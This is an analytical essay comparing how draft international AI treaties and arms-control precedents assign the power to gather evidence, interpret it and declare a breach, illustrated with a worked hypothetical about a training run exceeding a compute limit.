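The two most detailed drafts of an AI treaty let a council of governments find that a country has broken the rules, but they also let a single government attack another country's data centres on its own judgement, without waiting for the council. Several less detailed plans focus on gathering evidence and do not settle who would declare a breach.

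One of the drafts, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two drafts share much of their wording, and both would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

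Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The book's drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law", and Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, was still promoting their agreement in May 2026.

### Plans that start with the evidence

Early writing on AI treaties drew heavily on arms control. In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification for lessons that could apply to AI, and in 2024 Wasil and others did the same with several dual-use technologies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

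Researchers who study verification often leave the design of the verifying body to diplomats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research but stays "agnostic" about that design, calling it "primarily a political rather than technical question". But the political and technical questions are hard to separate, because somebody has to decide in advance what a failed check would prove.

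*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would first have countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep these controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. In the third phase, scientists would work towards transformative AI under human control. National regulators would judge companies, since they could shut down training runs and revoke licences. The plan's executive summary does not specify who would judge a government that protected one of its own companies.

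*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development. The institutes might order a pause because a model looked dangerous, even if its developer had obeyed every rule, so a pause would not necessarily mean they had found a breach.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, separates the jobs most clearly. It suggests a council for "key political decisions", an agency to monitor implementation, and an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes. If that mechanism could rule on breaches, neither the inspectors nor a vote of governments would decide whether a state had broken the treaty. The test ban, the IAEA and the OPCW have no comparable mechanism.

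AI 2040's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies more on the threat of retaliation. Under a deal between the United States and China, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapsed.

A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries would hesitate to sign an agreement that merely gave the two powers a well-informed way to use brute force. It contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its system for settling disputes. The objection is fair, but the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it.

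Official texts offer little guidance so far. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty instruments, lists no power to halt AI in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment made this year. This is only indirect evidence, because a power to halt differs from a power to find a breach.

### Who has inspected whom since 1959?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 study from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties.

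Andersson Sundén and colleagues call this strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate. The data do show that large treaties use institutions more often, plausibly because hundreds of governments cannot easily inspect each other. But even in multilateral treaties, institutions provided the inspectors less than half the time. The data also cover only who inspected, not who interpreted the results or declared a breach.

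Another of their findings seems to be wrong. They report that every clause in the dataset forbidding interference with national technical means comes from a bilateral treaty, and conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting these means would be new. But the test ban is multilateral, and its Article IV already has such a clause, as Scher and colleagues note.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW, with monitoring based partly on the CTBTO's. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and information that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or a government's request. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

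This settles who starts an inspection, but the proposal does not name a body that would declare a breach. The inspectors' results could also be difficult to interpret, because inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, not just whether a banned substance was present. People who can judge that are expensive to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

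| Proposal | Who collects evidence | Who interprets it | Who finds a breach | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, for comparison | Secretariat and states | Secretariat screens events, states judge them | Each state for itself; the Executive Council "shall address" concerns | States, the Council, the Conference or the UN |
| If Anyone Builds It | International agency and states | Mainly the agency's staff | Executive Council, if it "determines there was a Treaty violation" | The Council, or any party with "credible evidence" |
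| Scher and colleagues | States, coordinated by a technical body | The technical body, and the United States and China separately | Executive Council, if it "determines there was a violation" | The Council, or any party with "credible evidence" |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Monitoring agency | Monitoring agency, perhaps with a scientific commission | Possibly the adjudication mechanism | Probably the council |
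| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Monitoring network and inspectors | Unspecified, apart from automatic triggers | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| *A Narrow Path*, executive summary | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified for states | National regulators, against companies |

### What would count as a breach?

Scher and colleagues leave less room for argument than a general ban on dangerous AI would, because they set limits in numbers of operations:

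| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The operator must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about three times as much. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The If Anyone Builds It draft also caps training runs and sets the same 16-chip threshold for groups of chips.

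The definitions settle some disputes that a numerical limit alone would leave open. Both drafts count the operations "done", which suggests that repeated calculations are included. Operations in a less precise format, such as 8-bit arithmetic, count in full. An operator that paused a run and resumed it as a second run would probably face the much lower limit on further training.

The approval rule makes some breaches easy to prove. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a medium-sized training run needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. If a company went ahead without permission, nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous to prove a breach. The IAEA Board similarly based its finding against Iran on years of poor cooperation.

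Article II of both drafts requires governments to assume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. This rule would cover a hospital group that trained an oversized medical model without an exemption. The assumption removes the need to prove intent, which inspectors could rarely do. But it also turns a dispute over the size of a training run into an accusation of trying to build superintelligence, and the available measurements may not show whether the run exceeded the limit.

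### Fifteen governments or two

The If Anyone Builds It draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the test ban. Its Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats but no veto. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, and a finding of breach also needs a majority. The test ban's Executive Council would need larger majorities.

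Under these rules, the United States or China could lose a vote on its own conduct. Neither would like that, but the treaty would work only if both joined.

Scher and colleagues solve this problem by giving the United States and China control. Their Executive Council begins with only these two members, though it could admit other powerful states later. All "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation's expert staff.

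Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret data centre in a third country that has joined the agreement. The United States and China could order an inspection, determine that the country had violated the agreement, and call for sanctions. Neither the accused country nor the other parties would have a vote, although the Council could invite some of the other parties to its discussions.

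If the data centre were in China, Beijing could block the inspection and probably the finding as well, though the draft does not define "proactive". The United States would then have to rely on its own conclusion, as it already insists on doing under the test ban. Under the draft, the United States and China would therefore jointly judge breaches by other countries, but each would have to judge the other's compliance for itself.

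Scher and colleagues say they modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stopping an inspection under that convention takes a vote of three-quarters of the Executive Council, whereas under their agreement one member out of two can stop it.

They argue that the design reflects who holds power over AI and that a small council can react quickly. Both points are reasonable, but India or France might still ask why it should accept verdicts from two rivals that can never be found in breach themselves.

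### Orders without a verdict

The staff in both drafts could not formally declare a state in breach under the dispute procedure, but they would have powers that the CTBTO's secretariat lacks. If they thought their methods could not show what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the staff could also pause an approved training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

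In neither case would anyone have to find a violation first. This makes some sense for a technology that could become dangerous while governments argue, but an operator might have to stop lawful work because the inspectors' instruments were not good enough to rule out a violation.

In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the staff, could set a new limit on training. The limit would take effect immediately and last for thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve it. The test ban's staff cannot do anything similar, because states approve the screening criteria and the treaty defines the ban.

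These powers would constrain some countries more than others. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto an order to switch off chips on its own territory, but Japan could not.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency comes closest to announcing a breach when it handles confidential data. It may share information about a declared training run only if it "determines" that the run violates the treaty, so that the parties can judge for themselves. An international body would therefore reach a conclusion before governments do, much as at the IAEA. The draft does not explain what would happen if the agency and the governments disagreed.

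### Intelligence for some

Both drafts treat national intelligence as a main source of evidence. They define "national technical means" to include cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites, which settles an old argument from the test ban talks. Countries may not interfere with each other's lawful collection or deliberately hide things from it, and they do not have to share what they find.

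Evidence from whistleblowers would also count, and parties would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. A challenge inspection needs only "credible information", so an engineer's testimony might be enough to justify one, whereas the test ban seems to rule out a request based on a defector's story alone. The Council could also act on the staff's analysis without waiting for a government to complain.

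The drafts differ over who sees the results. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body must give them everything it receives or produces and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Other parties have no such right. China objected to unequal access in the test ban talks, but under this agreement it would be one of the two countries with greater access.

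The two governments would probably insist on this. Neither would rely on someone else's summary for its security, and with full access each could check the staff's work. The other members could check a joint accusation against their own intelligence, but they would have no guaranteed access to the technical body's data. They would also have to trust the two powers with information about their own AI industries.

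### An attack on "credible evidence"

A party with a concern would normally begin by asking for an explanation. The other government must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Council can take up the case and ask for an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what both drafts call "Protective Actions".

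These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Under Article XII, a state may take them where there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. It does not need the Council's permission, but it may use force only as a last resort, must keep it proportionate and must publish a statement of its aims. The drafts do not specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, so in practice the attacking state would decide.

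Scher and colleagues hope governments will wait for the Council's ruling because the deadlines are short, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that stating the threat explicitly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit abuse. Waiting for a vote may look reckless to anyone who shares their view that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

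The standard of proof is lowest for the most dangerous step. The Council must determine that a violation took place before it can order extra monitoring, while a single government can bomb a data centre on evidence that only it needs to find credible. Other parties must not treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

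Scher and colleagues list the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. Those attacks followed a limited finding against Iran by the IAEA Board, but Article XII would not require even a limited finding before an attack.

The Council would review each attack afterwards. It could condemn an attack by the United States or China if it had 15 members, but probably not if it had two members and a consensus rule, because the attacker would have to agree.

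Both proposals are also unclear about who decides when an attack must end. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, military action must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, but it is not clear whether the technical body or the Council would certify this. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives this job to the agency in one paragraph and to "AIAI" in another. The second name is presumably left over from an earlier version, but negotiators would need to correct it before anyone relied on the provision to end an attack.

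## Should an AI verification body stop at reporting evidence?

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider creating a body to oversee the most capable AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the body would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. "Verify compliance" could mean sending governments the evidence, telling them what it probably shows, or declaring that a state has broken the rules.

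### The case for leaving judgement to states

The case for a body that only reports evidence combines arguments that specialists have made about AI and nuclear treaties. The first of its four premises is that states will host sensors only for a body they consider neutral. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute think tank, argues that a verifier with leading AI companies of its own could go easy on them or use inspections to spy on rivals. An international staff would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might lose its reputation for neutrality as soon as it accused a host.

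Governments already admit inspectors who may accuse them. The IAEA's staff must report non-compliance, and they still carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Governments accept this partly because they want to use civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a country may keep using its chips as long as inspectors can check them. A government that would otherwise lose the use of its chips might well admit a body that judged it. Avoiding accusations does not guarantee access either. The CTBTO does not accuse governments of breaches, but Russian monitoring stations stopped sending it data in 2019.

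The second premise is that governments hold secret intelligence that the body could not weigh. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the IAEA's detection of covert nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to give an international technical body a self-sufficient intelligence service, so the body they propose would rely on governments for intelligence. A body that saw only part of the evidence might clear a site that a government knew was breaking the rules.

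This is a good reason for the body to explain the basis for its conclusion, but a weaker reason for it to reach no conclusion. Governments have given the IAEA satellite images and documents, and the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. An AI body could likewise inspect in response to a tip, then base its conclusion on what its own inspectors found. A government might still mislead the inspectors by choosing which tips to pass on.

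The third premise is that states must carry out any response, so they should judge whether it is justified. Harack and colleagues even define verifiability as how far the states involved can determine whether others are complying. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Daley expects the same kind of argument over limits on AI training.

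But governments can agree how much uncertainty to accept before any of them is under suspicion, then let someone else apply the standard. Similarly, a court can rule on a case and leave enforcement to the police. The comparison is imperfect because no police force can compel a great power, and governments that would bear the cost of sanctions will first want to be convinced. An assessment from staff they trusted might help convince them.

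The last premise is that a body would lose authority if governments ignored its verdicts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that in Iran's case inspectors could identify non-compliance, but the consequences took decades to follow. Yet the IAEA has kept inspecting elsewhere. It lost credibility in Washington by missing much of Iraq's early weapons programme, so being wrong may do more damage than being ignored. Governments can also ignore evidence, and a body that circulated alarming data for years without a response might look as powerless as one whose verdicts had no effect.

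### Why raw evidence may not be enough

Most governments could not analyse training evidence themselves, because few people anywhere can. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which drew about 40 people. The attendees concluded that almost nobody in mainland China was working on the subject. The 21 governments seem aware of the problem, since their statement asks that countries in every region have access to the expertise to judge the technology.

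A shared analysis can also spread mistakes. If 150 governments relied on one team's method, a flaw in it would mislead all of them, and most would have nobody who could spot it. The body could publish its methods and let national experts challenge the results, though this would mainly help countries that have them.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for a body that only reports data. Baker and colleagues explain that a test best protects an operator's secrets when it reveals only a pass or a fail. More detailed results would help inspectors understand a failure, but even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm. If only a pass-or-fail result can leave the facility, the body has no raw evidence to send to governments.

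Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could handle the most sensitive tests of a monitoring system, keeping its methods secret but releasing its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. A similar panel could examine confidential evidence about a particular site. It would have a great deal of power, because outsiders could not check its work. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly objects that the plan in *AI 2040* would still require governments to trust the inspectors, the rules for classifying computer work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settled disputes.

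Even a body that tried to report only facts would have to decide what counts as one training run. Daley asks how a treaty should add up a run that is spread across several companies or countries. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, and three companies each perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations on the same model. The body could list three runs, each below the limit, or one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would in effect report a breach.

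States could write rules for adding up runs, as they have agreed how many stations must detect an event before it enters the test ban's reviewed bulletin. But the rules could quickly become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection protocols of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Between revisions, the staff would have to apply old rules to new methods, and their decisions could be worth a lot of money to particular companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI governance institution. Companies seeking to capture one would have an obvious place to start in technical decisions that few governments follow.

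Governments may also keep quiet about a breach by a powerful country or its ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have not historically called for challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect. The United States has accused both China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, so great powers do accuse each other. A small country that depends on Chinese trade or American protection has much more to lose by accusing China or the United States.

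International staff could raise a concern without waiting for a government to take the lead, but they would face pressure too. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for the whole organisation. They would also appoint its head, and either could veto its decisions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* recommends rules that prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves, but the powerful states would first have to accept those rules.

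Delay could also matter more under an AI treaty than under the test ban. By the time a seismometer records a nuclear test, the explosion is over, and inspectors hurry only to find evidence before it fades. A large training run takes weeks, so inspectors could still stop it. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

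The need for speed does not show that the staff should decide who has broken the treaty, because governments could set themselves short deadlines or let the staff order a brief pause while investigating. Baker and colleagues list such a pause, which does not require anyone to find a breach, among the possible responses to ambiguous findings. They also point out that detecting a violation a few hours sooner may help little if governments then need days to deliberate.

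### Four possible designs

These arguments do not force a choice between circulating data and announcing breaches. There are at least two designs in between:

| Design | What the body does | What states decide | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Circulates measurements | What the measurements show, whether there was a breach, and the response | The test ban's raw data |
| Technical conclusion | States what probably happened and how confident it is | Whether there was a breach, and the response | The OPCW's findings on Syria |
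| Automatic inspection | Sends inspectors when a measurement crosses a limit | The limit in advance, and what to do about the results | The compute triggers of Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Finding unless overturned | Declares a breach | Whether to vote the finding down, and the response | No exact example |

A technical conclusion can be hard to separate from a legal one. *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from the Aachen-based research project VeSPoTec, argues that a lack of detailed guidance on non-compliance has put the IAEA's staff in a delicate position. An AI treaty could avoid some of this trouble by specifying which questions its verification staff should answer, such as how many operations a site performed.

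*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists four possible triggers for an automatic inspection: computing patterns that do not fit the declared work, credible reports from outsiders, missing reports from the operator, and training runs above an agreed limit.

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements and concluded that treaties should prioritise deep access for inspectors and automatic triggers. They gave both features extra weight in the score, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The score also measures what a treaty provides for rather than how many cheats it caught. They expect reporting duties and triggers to transfer to AI more easily than deep access. An AI treaty might therefore trigger inspections automatically but let inspectors see very little.

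**If a finding of violation stood unless overturned**, its opponents would have to collect votes, rather than its supporters as is usual. The closest AI proposal is by Scher and colleagues. It lets many staff decisions stand unless vetoed, but not findings of violation.

### One data centre under each design

Suppose Ardia and Belmar, the two invented countries that quarrelled over a nuclear test, have joined a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. At the start of 1 June, a company in Belmar begins a run on 10,000 chips like those in the earlier calculation. It has declared 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the limit, and plans to finish at the end of 30 June.

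The body's staff can tell from the site's power meter only that the chips are working at between 20 and 60 per cent of capacity. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the run passes the limit on 20 June. At 40 per cent it passes the limit late on 29 June, and at 20 per cent it finishes without reaching the limit.

In the timetable below, the deadlines of five days to answer a question and 24 hours to admit inspectors come from Scher and colleagues. The rest is invented. An inspection begins automatically when the highest estimate passes the limit. The staff declare a breach only when they think one is more likely than not, and states then have a week to overturn the finding.

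| Design | Who acts first | Position when the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Ardia's analysts see a possible breach on 20 June, and Ardia questions Belmar | Belmar answered on 25 June, and the two governments are still arguing |
| Technical conclusion | The body publishes its odds at the end of 22 June | Governments have had eight days to agree on an inspection or a pause |
| Automatic inspection | The body calls an inspection on 20 June, and inspectors enter the next day | Inspectors have had over a week to check the work |
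| Finding unless overturned | The body declares a breach on 30 June | The finding will stand unless states overturn it by 7 July |

The design that gives the staff the most authority is the slowest here, because a careful staff would wait for better evidence before declaring a breach. The staff could move faster if the treaty also let them carry out inspections.

To calculate the odds, suppose the staff treat every level of chip use between 20 and 60 per cent of capacity as equally likely. By the end of 22 June, the run has passed the limit only if the chips have been working at more than 52.6 per cent of capacity. The chance of that is (60 − 52.6) / 40, or about 18 per cent. By the end of 30 June, the chance that the run has passed the limit rises to about 54 per cent.

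What a government should do with these odds depends on how it compares two mistakes. Let p be the chance of a breach, F the cost of acting against an innocent operator, and M the cost of failing to stop a guilty one. If acting would in fact stop the violation, it is worthwhile when:

p > F / (F + M)

Ardia thinks a missed violation would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary pause, so it would order a pause whenever the probability of a violation was above 10 per cent. A government that thinks the two mistakes equally bad would wait until the probability passed 50 per cent. The two could accept the same analysis and still disagree about what to do. This is a good reason to leave the response to governments, but also to give them a technical conclusion, because they need an estimate of the probability and most could not work one out from power-meter readings.

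How certain a government needs to be also depends on the response it is considering. An inspection does little harm if the operator turns out to be innocent, so a fairly low probability of a breach can justify it. Bombing the data centre would require near certainty, even for a government that greatly feared the model.

### If Belmar was honest

Suppose the company did exactly what it declared. If the body reports only data, the false alarm is Ardia's mistake, so Ardia loses credibility and the body keeps its reputation. But no neutral party clears Belmar, and many governments will probably believe whichever country they already trusted.

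If the staff had issued a technical conclusion, they would not have been wrong to give odds of 54 per cent. But the public might have treated the estimate as an accusation, much as readers took the CTBTO's first statement about Lop Nor for a verdict, and Belmar's company could have lost customers before anyone corrected the impression.

An automatic inspection would take up some of the company's time and might expose some of its secrets. If inspectors switched off all 10,000 chips for five days, the lost computing would be worth about $2.4 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume in one of their estimates. The company could probably absorb that loss once. But if real sites behaved like the simulated ones described earlier, a body monitoring 500 of them would get about 180 false alarms a year. If one site broke the rules and set off a single alarm, more than 99 per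 cent of the year's alarms would be false. Inspecting after every alarm would therefore be expensive, and a body that declared a breach each time would almost always be wrong.

Repeated checks could also reveal more than any single check. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Belmar could restrict access for fear of such leaks, which would leave Ardia more uncertain and lead it to demand even more access. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder to reach.

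A false finding of breach would do the most damage. Belmar would officially be in breach unless enough governments voted to overturn the finding, and abstaining would in effect support it. A great power could probably get enough votes to overturn a finding against itself, but Belmar might not be able to.

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, Ardia could also cite the body's mistaken finding as "credible evidence" for attacking the data centre.

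### If Belmar was cheating

Now suppose the chips ran at 60 per cent of capacity and performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. By 1 July the company has a finished model and may have copied it, so switching off the chips would not undo the violation.

If the body reported only data, Belmar could take the full five days to answer Ardia's question and then dispute the analysis until the run ended. Ardia might be the only one who felt responsible for pressing the matter.

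A technical conclusion would give more governments a reason to act, but each might wait until a breach looked more likely. A cheat could exploit this by spreading suspicious work over several sites. Suppose four sites each have an independent 30 per cent chance of having broken the rules. No single site is likely to have done so, but the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring this strategy with partial penalties for ambiguous cases, which would mean knowingly punishing some innocent operators.

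Automatic inspection gives the best chance of catching the run in time, but only because this trigger uses the highest estimate. If the treaty used the middle estimate, the body would call the inspection late on 29 June and the inspectors would enter on the last day of the run. With the lowest estimate, there would be no inspection. Negotiators could therefore make automatic inspection almost useless by choosing a lower estimate, a technical detail that few people would notice.

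Better instruments would narrow the range, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that some of the most useful, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training, do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

A less obvious danger of the fourth design is that if a body has the authority to declare breaches, its silence will look like approval. Suppose its staff examined Belmar's readings on 22 June and decided that odds of 18 per cent were too low for a finding. Ardia would then have to persuade other governments to act against a site where the official experts had declined to find a breach.

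None of the designs would help much if the run happened at a site nobody knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to control chips in monitored buildings even as dangerous training needs less computing, because they could shut the buildings down as a last resort. They think finding hidden sites will become unworkable first. The body would then depend heavily on whistleblowers and whatever intelligence agencies chose to share, however much authority it had over known sites.

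### Matching the design to the rule

A treaty could use different designs for different rules. None of the works discussed above proposes the combination below, which follows from the costs in the Belmar example:

| Rule | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Duty to declare chips and report training runs | Finding unless overturned |
| Cap on the number of chips a country owns | Automatic inspection, then a finding unless overturned |
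| Limit on the operations in a training run | Automatic inspection, then a technical conclusion |
| Ban on dangerous capabilities | Technical conclusion |

The body's staff would know whether a required report had arrived, so they could declare a breach of a reporting duty with little risk of error. The state should have a few days to explain before the finding took effect, since some reports would be late for innocent reasons. Governments would still decide whether a missing report deserved a penalty.

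A cap on chips is also fairly easy to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that computing resources are measurable, which allows clear benchmarks. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would only need to know whether the owner had large undeclared clusters, not what the chips were doing. If the cap were 10,000 chips and inspectors counted 12,000, it would take little judgement to decide that the owner had breached it.

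Showing that a country has obeyed the cap is harder than showing a breach, because the country could have more chips elsewhere. The body could therefore declare a breach with some confidence, but it should present compliance as a technical conclusion with a stated chance of error.

A numerical limit on training would prevent arguments over vague wording. Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps are common in treaties for this reason, and cite the 1974 agreement that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. But Belmar's case shows that the parties can agree on a number and still not know whether a training run exceeded it. Inspectors should go in early, when the highest plausible estimate passes the limit, and the staff should then report the likely total with a range. Governments would decide whether that evidence justified stopping the run.

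A **ban on dangerous capabilities** leaves the most to judgement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that nuclear safeguards rely on measurable quantities and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it would help someone build a weapon.

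A formal finding of breach could hide that disagreement, so the staff should publish their confidence and any dissents as far as secrecy allows. The 21 governments' statement is compatible with this approach because crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting of states, not directly to a verdict.

Such a meeting might come too late if a model looked capable of causing a catastrophe within days. The staff could be allowed to order a short pause that would end automatically unless governments renewed it. The time limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken order, and nobody would have to decide first whether the developer had broken a rule.
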